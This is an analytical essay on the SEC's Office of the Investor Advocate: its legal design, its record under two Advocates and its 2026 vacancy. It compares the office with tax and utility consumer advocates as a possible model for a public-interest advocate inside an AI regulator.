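# The SEC Office of the Investor Advocate as a model for public-interest advocates in AI regulation

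## Regulatory capture and the legal design of the Investor Advocate

The Office of the Investor Advocate is part of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets, investment funds and brokerage firms. Congress created it in section 915 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The office's head, the Investor Advocate, argues inside the agency for people who invest their savings. The Advocate also reports to Congress twice a year, without showing the reports to the Commission first, but has no power to make or block a rule.

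Congress created the Office of the Investor Advocate when critics were attacking the SEC for failures that included missing the warning signs of Bernard Madoff's multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme. As Reuters observed in *The SEC’s new investor advocate takes on tough assignment*, it seems odd that an agency with a duty to protect investors should need an official to remind it of them. A similar official could in principle sit inside an agency that regulates frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether this would help depends on the problem the office is meant to address and the powers it has.

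### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a regulator's persistent tendency to put the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up a commission to supervise the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision and that the older it got, the more it would lean towards the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

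Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose regulatory capture far too readily, and their definition is stricter than the common one. It requires that the industry itself shift policy towards its interests, by intent and action. Under this definition, anyone who alleges capture must offer an account of the public interest that others can contest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry had a motive or that firms benefited is not enough.

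They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. An internal advocate is an official inside a regulator who argues for one under-represented group and can make recommendations but not decisions. Such an advocate makes sense mainly as a remedy for weak capture, because recommendations alone would do little to fix a strongly captured agency.

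*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins its account of why regulators favor the firms they regulate with material reward, the motive in traditional theories. An agency may depend on those firms for funds, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Kwak's worst example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator that seems to have courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax treatment.

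Dependence on industry information can affect even officials who want nothing from the firms. They need facts that the firms hold and may lack the means to check them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whom Kwak cites, adds that administrative law makes this worse because an agency has to consider every submission, which allows an interest group to overwhelm it with complex material.

Kwak focuses on "cultural capture", or capture through a shared outlook. Regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, higher in status, or part of their social circle. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and the stars then received better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial institution.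 When a company executive mistook an employee of the institution's regular regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

This evidence is suggestive, and Kwak concedes that in most cases no one can prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. Carpenter and Moss would count a shared outlook as capture only if firms had deliberately cultivated it to the public's detriment. The disagreement matters more for assigning blame than for designing a remedy, since an agency that hears mainly one side may come to favor it whether or not anyone planned that.

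*Suing the SEC* (2026) summarises a line of theoretical scholarship that predicts the SEC's rules will favour large public companies and the lawyers, investment banks and auditors who deal with the agency repeatedly. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the evidence on the revolving door (the movement of staff between the agency and the industry) inconclusive. They see greater danger in agenda-setting and in a shared way of talking about markets. Neither work settles the matter by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The case for an Investor Advocate therefore rests on a plausible but unproven risk, which is perhaps enough to justify a remedy this mild.

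### Why a few firms outspend millions of investors

Simple arithmetic underlies the three routes, and has been familiar since the economist George Stigler's 1971 work. In a hypothetical example, a proposed rule would ban a fee that earns five firms $20 million each, or $100 million in total. The fee and the bad products that come with it cost ten million investors $15 each, or $150 million in total. Every $2 million of lobbying, by either side, shifts the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points.

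A firm that spends $2 million on lobbying protects an expected $4 million (20% of $20 million), so lobbying is profitable for it even if the other four firms contribute nothing.

Spending the same $2 million would be far better value for the investors as a group, since each would pay 20 cents for an expected return of $3, or $30 million in total. But each investor gets the $3 if the others pay, whether or not he does. His own 20 cents changes the chance of adoption by only two in a hundred million, which is worth about three hundred-thousandths of a cent to him. The time it would take him to find out that the proposal exists is worth more than that. So only the firms lobby, although the investors stand to lose more.

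The model leaves out voting, and critics object that politicians may well listen to large groups of voters over small groups with money. Kwak grants the point for elections and for moments of high publicity. The objection has less force afterwards, when an agency turns a statute into detailed rules. A coalition of hundreds of organisations campaigned for financial reform while Congress debated it in 2009 and 2010, but was much less present than the industry once agencies began writing the rules. In early 2011 the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, estimated that more than 90% of 475 meetings in five months had been with larger institutions or corporations.

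With an official advocate, nobody has to volunteer the 20 cents, because the government pays one person to follow the proposal on behalf of all ten million.

### The internal advocate and its relatives

*Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) gives the fullest account of why such a person might work from inside the agency. A regulatory contrarian, as the paper defines it, has close ties and privileged access to a regulator but keeps some independence through its own budget, staff or priorities. It studies the regulator and the market and reports on what is going wrong. It can only persuade, using its position, its reports and its access to officials and the press. McDonnell and Schwarcz sort the existing financial contrarians into ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and researchers.

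They claim only that contrarian offices can "modestly limit" the risk that regulators fail to adapt to new dangers, whether by not making rules or by not changing old ones. Kwak applied the idea to cultural capture, suggesting independent "devil's advocates" within agencies who would force regulators to justify their positions with evidence. Kwak draws on an experiment in which opposing litigants' self-serving bias disappeared after they had to list the weaknesses of their own cases. The parallel is imperfect because the litigants had to do the exercise themselves, while a commissioner can leave an advocate's memo unread.

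An internal advocate should help most when a regulator depends on industry for information, because it can bring other facts and check those already presented. It may also help somewhat when regulators share the industry's outlook. It can do very little about material rewards such as future jobs, because its dissent does not change who offers them.

Several other offices superficially resemble the Office of the Investor Advocate. None of them makes the regulator's policy, so it is mostly useful to compare what information each office may see and what it may say. In the table, SRO stands for self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under government supervision. The main example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises.

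| Office | What it may see | What it may say | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal advocate, such as the Investor Advocate | Documents of the regulator and of SROs, so far as its work requires | Views on policy, to the regulator and to Congress | Nothing |
| Inspector general | The agency's internal records | Findings on how the agency runs itself | What to audit or investigate |
| Ombuds | Mainly the facts of individual complaints | Help to the complainant, and advice on recurring problems | Nothing |
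| Advisory committee | What the agency and its own members supply | Collective advice on policy | Nothing |
| Outside public advocate | What it can obtain as a party to a proceeding | Evidence and argument for consumers | Nothing in the case itself, though many can appeal to a court |

The inspector general is the easiest to confuse with an advocate, because both criticise the agency from within. In 2025 the SEC's inspector general audited part of the agency's rulemaking process. The auditors examined procedures and internal controls, not whether the rules were good for investors. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Observations on the SEC’s Rulemaking Process* (2025), they also gave management a draft to review about six weeks before the final version. If the Investor Advocate gave management a draft of a report to Congress to review, it would defeat the purpose of section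 915.

Public advocates outside the regulator have a longer history than internal ones. In *Perilous Proxies*, Stein calls outside advocates "proxy advocates" and finds that most are in the states, where they represent customers of regulated utilities. The federal ones of the 1970s did not last. An outside advocate is independent of the head of the regulator but must formally request documents. An internal advocate gives up some of that independence to work inside the agency.

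### Section 915, clause by clause

The law on the office is short. It takes up subsection (g) of the U.S. Code's *Securities and Exchange Commission* section, 15 U.S.C. 78d.

Five commissioners run the SEC, one of them as Chair. The Chair appoints the Investor Advocate "in consultation with" the Commission, so the other commissioners may give an opinion but have no vote. The Advocate must have experience advocating for investors' interests "from the perspective of investors" and reports directly to the Chair. The Advocate's salary must equal the highest rate among the other senior executives who report to the Chair, which removes one way to punish an Advocate who challenges the agency.

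Section 915 bars anyone who has worked for the SEC in the past two years from becoming Investor Advocate, and it bars a former Advocate from working there for five years after leaving. The first bar keeps out insiders with loyalties to colleagues, and the second stops an Advocate from using the job to get a better one at the agency. With these bars, Congress was guarding against capture by the agency, not by the industry. Under section 915, an Advocate may come from one brokerage firm and leave for another, subject only to the ethics rules that bind federal officials generally.

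The Advocate may hire independent counsel, researchers and support staff as the Advocate "deems necessary". The Advocate must consult the Chair first but does not need the Chair's consent. In practice, the money available for salaries limits this power.

**Functions.** Congress gave the Advocate five:

- to help retail investors, meaning ordinary individuals, with significant problems they have with the SEC or an SRO;
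- to identify changes in SEC regulations or SRO rules that would benefit investors;
- to identify problems that investors have with financial firms and investment products;
- to analyse how proposed SEC regulations and SRO rules might affect investors;
- to propose changes, "to the extent practicable", to the Commission and to Congress.

The fourth function involves the Advocate in rulemaking before the Commission votes. The fifth is broad enough that the proposals to Congress may include personnel changes. The SEC's list of *Recommendations From the Investor Advocate* illustrates the office's daily work. In a single month of 2018, the Advocate advised FINRA on how brokers get complaints erased from their records and advised the SEC on an exchange's plan to slow down certain trades.

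**Access to documents.** The Commission must ensure that the Advocate has "full access" to the documents of the Commission and any SRO, "as necessary to carry out the functions of the Office". This clause most clearly separates the Advocate from an outside campaigner. It is open to dispute because the subsection doesn't say who decides what is necessary. In *Office of Investor Advocate Report on Activities*, Fleming (2021), the first Advocate, described waiting more than nine months for a staff analysis that the clause should have made available immediately.

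**Reports to Congress.** The Advocate must send two reports a year to the Senate banking committee and the House financial services committee. The first, due by 30 June, covers objectives for the coming fiscal year. The second, due by 31 December, covers the past year's activities. It must summarise the most serious problems investors met and include an inventory of them, showing what action the SEC or an SRO took and how long each problem has been listed. If no action has been taken, the Advocate must give the reasons and identify any official responsible. The activities report may not contain confidential information, so the Advocate cannot use it to show the committees sensitive documents that the Advocate is able to read.

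**The ban on prior review.** The Advocate sends two reports a year straight to the congressional committees. No one else at the SEC, including the commissioners, may review or comment on them first, nor may the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that ordinarily clears agencies' views on legislation. The Advocate can therefore criticise the Chair to Congress without first asking the Chair. The SEC's page of *Investor Advocate Reports to Congress* lists 24 reports from June 2014 to December 2025, all filed by their deadlines. The ban does not cover anything else the office writes.

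**The duty to answer.** The Commission must establish, by regulation, procedures that require a formal response to each of the Advocate's recommendations within three months. A response that rejects the recommendation satisfies the duty. The duty covers only recommendations submitted to the Commission, so it does not require FINRA or Congress to answer. Still, most critics of an agency are never guaranteed a formal answer by a deadline, and the deadline makes it harder for the Commission to blame its silence on a busy schedule.

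### What Congress withheld

The Investor Advocate has no vote on the Commission and no veto over its rules. Subsection (g) does not require the commissioners to answer a recommendation before they vote, and it does not give the Advocate standing to sue (the right to bring a case in court). When Fleming concluded that the SEC had adopted a rule in 2020 in breach of the access clause, the available remedy was to ask Congress or the next Commission to undo it. Any court challenge would have had to come from investors, although Fleming wrote that they "should not have to bear the expense of litigation".

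The office has no separate budget either. The Chair's office controls its money, as Fleming complained in the same report. Cohen (2021), in *Investor Advocate Rebukes SEC, Calls for Rule Reversals and Legislation*, relays the request for a "ring-fenced" sum that the Chair could not control. Congress could have included such a protection. In the same Dodd-Frank Act, it told the SEC's inspector general to handle certain suggestions and allegations and, as the U.S. Code provides, paid for that work from a dedicated fund.

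Commissioners serve five-year terms, but subsection (g) sets no term for the Investor Advocate, no limit on removal, and no deadline for filling a vacancy. The power to appoint usually carries the power to dismiss, so the Chair can presumably remove an Advocate who causes offence, subject to any protection under general employment law. A Chair who wants to avoid a dispute can instead wait for the Advocate to leave and then delay appointing a successor.

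The SEC named Fleming its first Investor Advocate in February 2014, more than three years after the Act. Cohen attributes the delay at least partly to the congressional appropriations committees, whose approval the SEC needed to move funds. The statute set no deadline for appointing the Advocate, though it gave the first Advocate 180 days from appointment to choose an ombudsman.

A later addition to the same section shows that Congress had other designs available. The Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation, who represents small companies seeking to raise money and their investors, has nearly the same functions, access and freedom from prior review. But the whole Commission appoints this advocate, who answers to all the commissioners rather than to the Chair alone, so the post depends less on one person. This second office also shows that an internal advocate is a way to amplify a group's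 voice, and that Congress may provide one for businesses as readily as for savers.

### The Ombuds and the Investor Advisory Committee

The Investor Advocate appoints and supervises the Ombuds ("Ombudsman" in the statute), who acts as a liaison between retail investors and the SEC or a self-regulatory organization. The Ombuds must set up safeguards to keep communications confidential. The Ombuds also reports to the Advocate twice a year, and the Advocate must include these reports in those sent to Congress, so individual complaints can become evidence about policy. The SEC Office of the Investor Advocate's *Report on Objectives* for fiscal 2026 drew on the Ombuds's files to warn the congressional committees of continuing complaints about financial fraud, much of which began on social media.

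Section 911 of the Dodd-Frank Act established the Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the SEC on regulatory priorities, investment products, fees and disclosure. The Investor Advocate holds a seat by statute, and the Advocate's office has provided staff support since 2014. The Commission may reject the committee's advice, but 15 U.S.C. §78pp requires it to promptly publish an assessment of each recommendation and state what action, if any, it intends to take. This duty is in one respect stronger than its duty to the Advocate, because section 915 requires a "formal" response to the Advocate's recommendations but does not require the Commission to publish it. An Advocate who wants a public response may do better to persuade the committee to make the recommendation.

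## How independent and effective the SEC office has been

The Investor Advocate can argue but not decide, so the office should be assessed separately on how much work it has done, whether it has openly disagreed with the Commission, and whether it has changed the Commission's decisions. The office documents its work in detail. Most of its open disagreements date from one Advocate's tenure, and it is hard to trace more than a few Commission decisions to its advice.

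### Two Advocates and three vacancies

Rick Fleming ran the office from February 2014 to July 2022, starting more than three years after the Dodd-Frank Act. The office's chief counsel, Marc Sharma, then served as acting director for about six months, according to Fund Directions' *SEC appoints new investor advocate*. Cristina Martin Firvida took over on 17 January 2023. She came from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, where she had directed lobbying on pensions, retirement savings and financial services. The SEC announced in *Cristina Martin Firvida to Conclude Tenure as Investor Advocate* (2025) that she would leave at the end of January 2026, and the post was still vacant that August.

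Between July 2010 and August 2026, the post had no permanent holder for about four and a half years, or more than a quarter of the time. Most of that was the delay in making the first appointment. Each departure since has left a gap of at least six months, which is a long time in an office whose powers nearly all belong to one official.

### What the activity figures measure

The SEC Office of the Investor Advocate's *Report on Activities* (2025) covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. Its opening totals show that the office was busy, but they count what it did or received rather than what changed.

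| Fiscal 2025 figure | What it counts | What would show influence |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 engagements | Meetings and events, a third of them with people or groups new to the office | A proposal that the office made, and the SEC adopted, because of what investors told it |
| 2,496 submissions to the Ombuds | Complaints, questions and other messages received | Problems solved, or rules changed after repeated complaints |
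| 14 rulemakings and staff statements | Documents reviewed | Wording that changed after the review |
| Over 250 SRO filings | Documents reviewed | Proposals that an SRO amended or withdrew after the office objected |

The number of engagements was 88 in fiscal 2021, 72 in 2022, 142 in 2023, 112 in 2024 and 120 in 2025. Fiscal 2023 had the most, even though the office had no permanent Advocate for more than three months at the start of that year. The number of engagements therefore doesn't measure the Advocate's standing with the Commission.

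Submissions to the Ombuds have grown since fiscal 2020, when the office received 1,647 requests (Society for Corporate Governance, 2021). This may be because more investors know about the office, or only because more of them need help. The Acting Ombuds wrote that her staff respond to a defrauded investor every day on average. About a third of the 2025 submissions (794) concerned the SEC, its investigations or an SRO, which are the matters the Ombuds is meant to handle. Another quarter (614) were either outside the SEC's jurisdiction or categorized as being of an "undetermined or harassing nature".

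The 250 SRO filings amount to about one per working day, a heavy load for a small legal staff. The SEC's *About Our Staff* (2015), a page the agency revises from time to time, listed six people on the office's legal team in September 2024 and four by February 2026. The annual report doesn't name any SRO proposal that changed because of the team's review. Some may have, since an exchange can quietly revise a filing after a telephone call, but nobody outside the SEC could tell from the number of filings.

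### How openly each Advocate disagreed

Fleming's 88-page report for fiscal 2020 is the clearest case of an Advocate using the freedom to write to Congress without prior review. Cooley PubCo's *SEC’s Investor Advocate bemoans 2020 agenda* (2021), a law firm's commentary, reports that Fleming found the year's rulemaking "disappointing" and thought that rules presented as modernisation had mostly weakened investor protection. He also complained that the Commission had not, among other things, fixed the outdated system for casting and counting shareholder votes. But he praised the SEC's quick response to the pandemic and, as Cohen notes, many parts of a new rule on how funds use derivatives.

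Fleming filed the report on 29 December 2020, days after Jay Clayton, who had chaired the Commission throughout the year under review, left the SEC. The Advocate depends on the Chair for funding and continued employment, so criticising a Chair who has left is less risky. But Fleming had also publicly opposed the Commission's plans in 2019, when Clayton was still in charge.

Martin Firvida's last report is about a quarter as long and does not object to any Commission decision. She thanked Chairman Paul Atkins and the other commissioners for supporting the office, especially its research. She wrote that the spread of new investment products and platforms had benefited individual investors overall, but that these investors urgently needed better disclosures.

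Her treatment of private markets shows how she worked. Atkins wanted to let more ordinary savers buy private investments, such as stakes in unlisted companies, which do not trade on public exchanges. The report repeated the office's earlier warnings that these investments come with less reliable disclosure, are hard to sell and carry a greater risk of fraud. It also summarised new research on accredited investors, people the rules consider wealthy or expert enough to buy most private offerings. The researchers found that 12.6% of Americans qualify, mostly because of their net worth, and that only 4.3% of those who qualify report owning such investments. Martin Firvida did not say whether the rules should change. This may well have made the agency more willing to listen to the office, but it left the Commission without a recommendation to accept or reject.

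She was not necessarily less independent than Fleming. She may have agreed with more of what the Commission did, and any private advice she gave would not appear in the public record. The report also contains a direct appeal to Congress, from the Acting Ombuds, for more money to fight investment fraud, but asking for a larger SEC budget does not put the office in conflict with the SEC.

Martin Firvida dissented publicly at least once. In March 2024 the Investor Advisory Committee took up a recommendation on digital engagement practices, the prompts, game-like features and tailored suggestions that trading apps use to influence customers. The SEC's *Investor Advisory Committee* page lists two statements of dissent, one from her and one from committee member Van Buskirk. She was disagreeing with fellow advisers to the Commission, not with the Commission itself. There is no sign that her dissent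 affected policy. In 2023 the Commission had proposed restricting how brokers and investment advisers use predictive technology on customers, and it withdrew the proposal in June 2025 under a new Chair.

### Whether decisions changed

Fleming's longest dispute with the Commission concerned proxy advisers, the firms that advise pension funds and other large shareholders on how to vote at company meetings. Many company executives thought these firms had too much power and wanted the SEC to restrict them. At an SEC conference in April 2019, Fleming urged the Commission to spend its time on other things. According to IR Impact's *SEC investor advocate cautions on proxy adviser controls* (2019), he said investors had told an SEC roundtable five months earlier that they were fairly happy with the service. He argued that if the advice was poor, the customers who paid for it should be the ones to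 complain.

The Commission went ahead anyway. In July 2020 it adopted conditions requiring proxy advisers to show their advice to the companies concerned and make sure that clients could learn of the companies' replies. Two months later it tightened the rules for small shareholders who wanted to put proposals to a vote. An investor with $2,000 of stock now had to hold it for three years instead of one.

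Fleming then asked Congress directly, in the fiscal 2020 report, to overturn both rules under the Congressional Review Act, but Congress overturned neither. The act lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities, subject to the president's signature.

In July 2022, the month Fleming left, the Commission dropped the main conditions on proxy advisers. This was roughly what Fleming had wanted, but the SEC by then had a new Chair and a new majority, who would probably have done it anyway. A federal appeals court struck down the 2022 reversal in 2024, and another held in 2025 that the SEC had no authority to regulate proxy voting advice in this way. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Atkins was again complaining of proxy advisers' outsized influence and urging investment advisers to rely less on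 any single source of voting advice. Over these seven years, the Commission's policy has followed the views of its majority far more closely than those of the Advocate.

In 2018 the Commission proposed Regulation Best Interest, a standard of conduct for brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers. The main argument was over whether brokers should owe customers a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty and care that already bound investment advisers. The Investor Advisory Committee voted 18 to 3 to ask for explicit fiduciary principles (Longo, *SEC's Own Investor Committee Says Reg BI Needs Fiduciary Principles*, 2018). Fleming's office offered the Commission evidence from a survey, which found among other things that most investors were getting no financial advice about their assets (Free Writings, *SEC Investor Advocate Report on Activities for Fiscal Year 2018*, 2019).

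The final rule of 2019 did not make brokers fiduciaries, so the committee's main request failed. But the Commission did use research from the SEC Office of the Investor Advocate. The office lists the rule among those that cite its work, and refers readers to three pages of an official explanation that runs to about 170. A citation is weaker proof of influence than it looks, because an agency can quote a survey as background or to support a decision it had already made.

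**Index-linked annuities.** The best evidence of the office's influence is a much less contentious rule, on registered index-linked annuities. These are insurance contracts whose value follows a stock market index, usually with limits on both gains and losses, and buyers often struggle to understand them. In 2022 Congress ordered the SEC to write a registration rule for them and to test the disclosures on investors. The office did the research and published it in fiscal 2023. The office says the Commission cited this work heavily in its proposed rule. The Commission cited it again in the final rule of July 2024.

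This case comes closer than the other two to showing how an internal advocate can matter. The office had economists who could run the tests, and the officials writing the rule needed the results. But they needed them because Congress had demanded testing, and neither the office's account nor the SEC's praise for the project identifies a specific disclosure that would have been worse without it. It seems reasonable to credit the office with a better-informed rule, though it's unclear how much better.

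Research is now probably the office's most dependable way of being heard. Between June 2017 and September 2025, its researchers completed 79 surveys and experiments and 19 projects based on interviews or similar methods. Every quarter they also invite 7,500 people to join a survey that follows the same investors over time. Commissioners can use such data whatever their politics, but they can also use it to support a rule that the Advocate would oppose.

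The Commission must answer the Advocate's recommendations within three months, and dated replies should make the Advocate's influence easy to study. The fiscal 2025 report describes no formal recommendations to the Commission, no replies from it, and no procedure for replies. If the Advocate made no formal recommendations that year, the Commission had nothing to answer. It is unclear whether the Commission ever issued the required regulation on replies, let alone followed it.

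The same report lacks the required inventory of investors' problems and of the officials responsible for inaction. It discusses private markets, confusing disclosures and fraud only in general terms. The Advocate thus did not use its best tool for embarrassing an agency that ignores a problem, and the Commission was not to blame.

These accounts of the office's work come from the office itself, SEC press releases, and journalists and lawyers who summarised its reports. None is an independent evaluation. A proper evaluation would compare the proposed rule, the Commission's reply and the final rule for every recommendation since 2014. It would also need interviews with SEC staff, because when an Advocate privately talks a colleague out of a bad idea, that success leaves no written record. The public record therefore probably exaggerates the office's failures, since newspapers mostly report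 the disputes it lost.

### The vacancy in 2026

After Martin Firvida left, the SEC Investor Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the Meeting on March 12, 2026* (2026) named no Advocate among the committee members, and on 11 August the SEC still listed the Advocate's seat as "Currently Vacant". News coverage up to early December mentions no successor, although a quiet appointment is possible. The Acting Ombuds's temporary term was also due to end in the month Martin Firvida left, with no Advocate to appoint a replacement.

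The staff kept working, and on 4 June Atkins thanked them for organising that day's committee meeting, in remarks reproduced by Mondo Visione, a financial news site. But they may not have sent Congress the office's report on its objectives for fiscal 2027, which was due on 30 June 2026. The report was missing from the SEC's page of Investor Advocate reports in late July, though this is weak evidence because nobody had updated that page since December. A more general list of the SEC's reports is better evidence. A copy from 10 July included a different report dated 1 July, so someone had updated the list after the deadline, but the Advocate's report was not there.

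The office may have filed late, or sent the report to the committees without posting it. The SEC's records of filing dates are not exact. The previous report reached Congress on 17 December 2025 according to an SEC announcement (2025), but on 23 December according to the SEC's list. The safest conclusion is that the report had not appeared in public by the deadline, after the previous 24 had all met theirs.

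If the office did miss the deadline, the vacancy alone does not explain it. The office also had no permanent Advocate in December 2022, yet it filed its annual report two weeks early with Sharma as acting director. An acting head can evidently keep the reports going if the agency names one and lets that person do the job. The next report, on fiscal 2026, is due by 31 December 2026, and whether it arrives will be better evidence of the state of the office than the missing page from July.

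Meanwhile the Commission was shrinking. Only three of a possible five commissioners attended the March committee meeting. In September Hester Peirce announced that she would leave on 2 October, according to *SEC Commissioner Peirce to leave agency* (Volkova, 2026). That left two commissioners, Atkins and Mark Uyeda, who issued the joint *Statement on Departure of Commissioner Hester Peirce* (2026). On 12 November President Trump nominated two more people, including the first Democrat chosen for the SEC in his second term, according to *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats* (Almazora, 2026). Even if the Senate confirms both, one seat will remain empty.

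The lack of an Advocate matters more when the Commission is small. Commissioners from the minority party often publish dissents and, unlike the Advocate, they can vote. With both members from the president's party and no Advocate, the SEC had no senior official whose role gave them a particular reason to object.

The Advocate's post had been empty for eight months before Peirce left, so the shrinking Commission did not cause the vacancy. The delay may be normal for this office, but in August the audit regulator that the SEC supervises was planning to close its own investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Atkins could appoint a new Investor Advocate at any time, and after October he had to consult only Uyeda.

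## What other public advocates show

Nobody can tell from the SEC office's record alone which parts of its design matter. Comparing it with several other public advocates helps, because each differs from it in one main way. The National Taxpayer Advocate can give orders. State utility advocates are outside the regulator and can often take it to court. The investor office at the US audit regulator had no basis in statute, and the SEC's small-business advocate works for companies. The comparisons are rough, since these offices also differ in size, subject and age.

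### Orders in individual cases

The National Taxpayer Advocate works inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people with tax problems that the ordinary channels have not fixed. Congress seems to have copied much of section 915 from the law on this older office. The tax code has the same rules on reports to Congress, responses to recommendations, and working for the agency before and after serving as advocate. But the Treasury Secretary appoints the Taxpayer Advocate and only consults the head of the IRS.

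The larger difference is that the Taxpayer Advocate can issue a Taxpayer Assistance Order under section 7811 of the tax code. Suppose the IRS has seized a shop's bank account over a tax debt, and the owner, who cannot pay this week's wages, asks the Taxpayer Advocate Service for help. To issue an order, the Advocate must find that the way the IRS is administering the law is causing or about to cause "significant hardship", which includes an immediate threat of adverse action or a delay of more than 30 days in resolving an account problem. Staff normally ask the IRS unit concerned to act first. If it refuses, the Advocate can order the IRS to release the money by a set date, or to take or stop some other action within the law. Only the Advocate, the IRS Commissioner or a deputy commissioner can change or cancel the order, and the Advocate must receive a written explanation.

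The IRS can therefore overrule the Taxpayer Advocate, but a very senior official has to do it and give reasons. At the SEC, nothing changes if officials ignore the Investor Advocate. The Taxpayer Advocate's orders each settle only one taxpayer's case. For wider problems, the Taxpayer Advocate can issue directives on procedure under authority delegated by the Commissioner, and otherwise has to persuade the IRS to act.

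The National Taxpayer Advocate's office has figures on how often its agency accepts its recommendations, which the SEC office lacks. According to the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel's *National Taxpayer Advocate releases the FY 2026 objectives report* (2025), the IRS agreed to implement 42 of the 77 administrative recommendations in the Advocate's 2024 year-end report, or 55%. This percentage shows that the IRS responds to the recommendations, but it is a poor measure of how far policy moved, because the IRS may not carry out the changes it agreed to and an agency will accept easy changes more readily than hard ones.

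The office's strong legal powers have not protected it from staff losses. Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS* reported that the Taxpayer Advocate Service had shrunk from 1,971 employees to 1,475, while the IRS as a whole lost 27% of its workforce. The Advocate, Erin Collins, could still warn Congress about the consequences. In January 2026 she told it that most taxpayers had fared well in 2025 but that those who ran into problems in the coming season would probably have a harder time, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Her office exists to help those taxpayers, but its power to issue orders is of little use to them if it lacks the staff to handle their cases.

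### A party in the hearing room

Local electricity networks are mostly monopolies, so a public utility commission in each state regulates what they charge, mainly through rate reviews that resemble trials. The commission decides what return the utility may earn on its shareholders' money and how to divide the costs among households, businesses and factories. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) reports that since the early 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates with a right to take part in these reviews. These offices are small, with average budgets of $1 million to $2 million and 10 to 15 staff in 2009. The governor or attorney general usually appoints the head. The National Council on Electricity Policy (NCEP, 2022) reports that the money comes from the state budget in some states and from a charge on utilities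 in others, and counted five states with no advocate.

An advocate receives everything the utility files in the case, can call expert witnesses and can appeal to a state court. The commission must base its decision on the evidence and explain why it preferred one position to another, or a court may overturn the decision. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, was seeking a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers there, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for substantially less. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045%.

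The commission might have chosen that figure anyway. Fremeth and colleagues examined all 1,349 major electricity rate reviews in the United States from 1980 to 2007, involving 186 utilities, to find out whether advocates generally make a difference.

Utilities usually decide when to ask for a review, and they may delay if they expect a hostile reception. Reviews in states with advocates will then tend to be ones in which the utility expected to do well, so a simple comparison understates the advocates' effect. The researchers therefore used a two-stage method, the Heckman selection model. They first estimated each utility's chance of a review in a given year, partly from changes in fuel costs and interest rates since its last one. They then compared the returns that commissions allowed, correcting for each review's likelihood. They also controlled for permanent differences between states,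 so the estimate depends on how returns changed within a state after it created an advocate.

The estimated effect on the allowed return, in percentage points, depends on the utility's share *s* of its state's electricity sales:

effect = −0.387 − 0.002 × *s*

At the average share in the reviews, about 31%, the reduction is 0.45 points. For a utility that supplies a whole state, it is 0.59 points. The researchers expected the effect to be greater for larger utilities, because an advocate with a fixed budget will concentrate on the biggest cases.

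The effect is modest relative to the average return of 13.5% that commissions allowed. For the average utility in 2007, it amounted to $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of operating income. A household saved only $6.12 a year, but the total is several times the budget of a typical advocate's office. It is mostly a transfer from shareholders to customers rather than a net gain to society.

Utilities in states with advocates were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in any given year. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities controlled their costs more tightly and postponed requests for higher prices. But delay doesn't always favour customers. When interest rates are falling, as they were for much of this period, a utility that avoids a review may keep a return the commission would now consider too high.

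Households gained more at the expense of other customers than from lower returns. Their prices fell relative to those for business and industry, by enough to save a household about $42 a year if the average price stayed the same. That is about seven times the saving from lower returns. It has little to do with capture, though, because the utility's shareholders don't pay for it. The estimate also rests on only three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007, as the researchers acknowledge.

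### Whether advocate states were different anyway

In *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) studied the 31 states that created advocates in the 25 years after 1970. They estimated that political conditions influenced this decision more than economic ones such as rising fuel costs. They found that governments under Democratic control were more likely to create an advocate when they were less sure of re-election, apparently to protect their policies from their successors. Such a government might also have pressed the commission for lower returns in other ways, so a researcher could credit the advocate with reductions that the government caused.

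To address this, Fremeth and colleagues controlled for the party in power and the party of the commissioners, among other things. They also used the existence of a state ombudsman, who takes no part in rate reviews, as an instrumental variable, meaning a factor that should predict whether a state has an advocate without itself affecting electricity prices. With this method, the estimated reduction in the allowed return rose to 0.83 points.

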